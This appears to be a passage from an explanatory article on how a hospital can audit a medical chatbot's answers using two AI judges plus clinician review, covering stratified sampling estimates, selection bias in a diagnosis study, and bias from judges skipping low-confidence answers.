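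A random sample of the undisputed answers would reveal both. If clinicians read 200 of the answers that both judges passed, they should find about eight bad ones. Scaling up to all 4,300 gives an estimate of 172, with a 95% interval from about 90 to 330. If they read 50 of the answers that both judges flagged, they should find about 40 bad ones. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives the correct total of 572.

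Clinicians would read 650 answers in all. Their ratings would estimate the overall share of bad answers about as precisely as ratings of 650 random answers, with a margin of error of roughly 2.4 percentage points. But they would find about 208 bad answers, compared with 74 in a random sample. Routing therefore helps a hospital that wants to stop or correct individual answers. If the hospital only wants to know how good the chatbot is, a random sample works just as well and is simpler.

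Shared mistakes like the 172 in this example do occur, as the jury's severe errors about safety in the South African study showed.

That study also shows how selecting cases distorts an error rate. The expert panels disagreed with the ward doctors' diagnoses in 137 of 300 cases (46%). But Rouillard and colleagues had picked more than half of the cases for their poor scores, so 46% is not a valid estimate of how often ward doctors at these hospitals are wrong.

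A hospital could also let a judge skip answers when its confidence is low. Dorner and colleagues warn that this can bias a comparison if the judge skips more answers from some systems than from others. A chatbot that gives many borderline answers would be scored mainly on its clear ones. To correct for this, clinicians would have to grade the skipped answers, or a random sample of them, and the hospital would have to include those grades in the chatbot's score.
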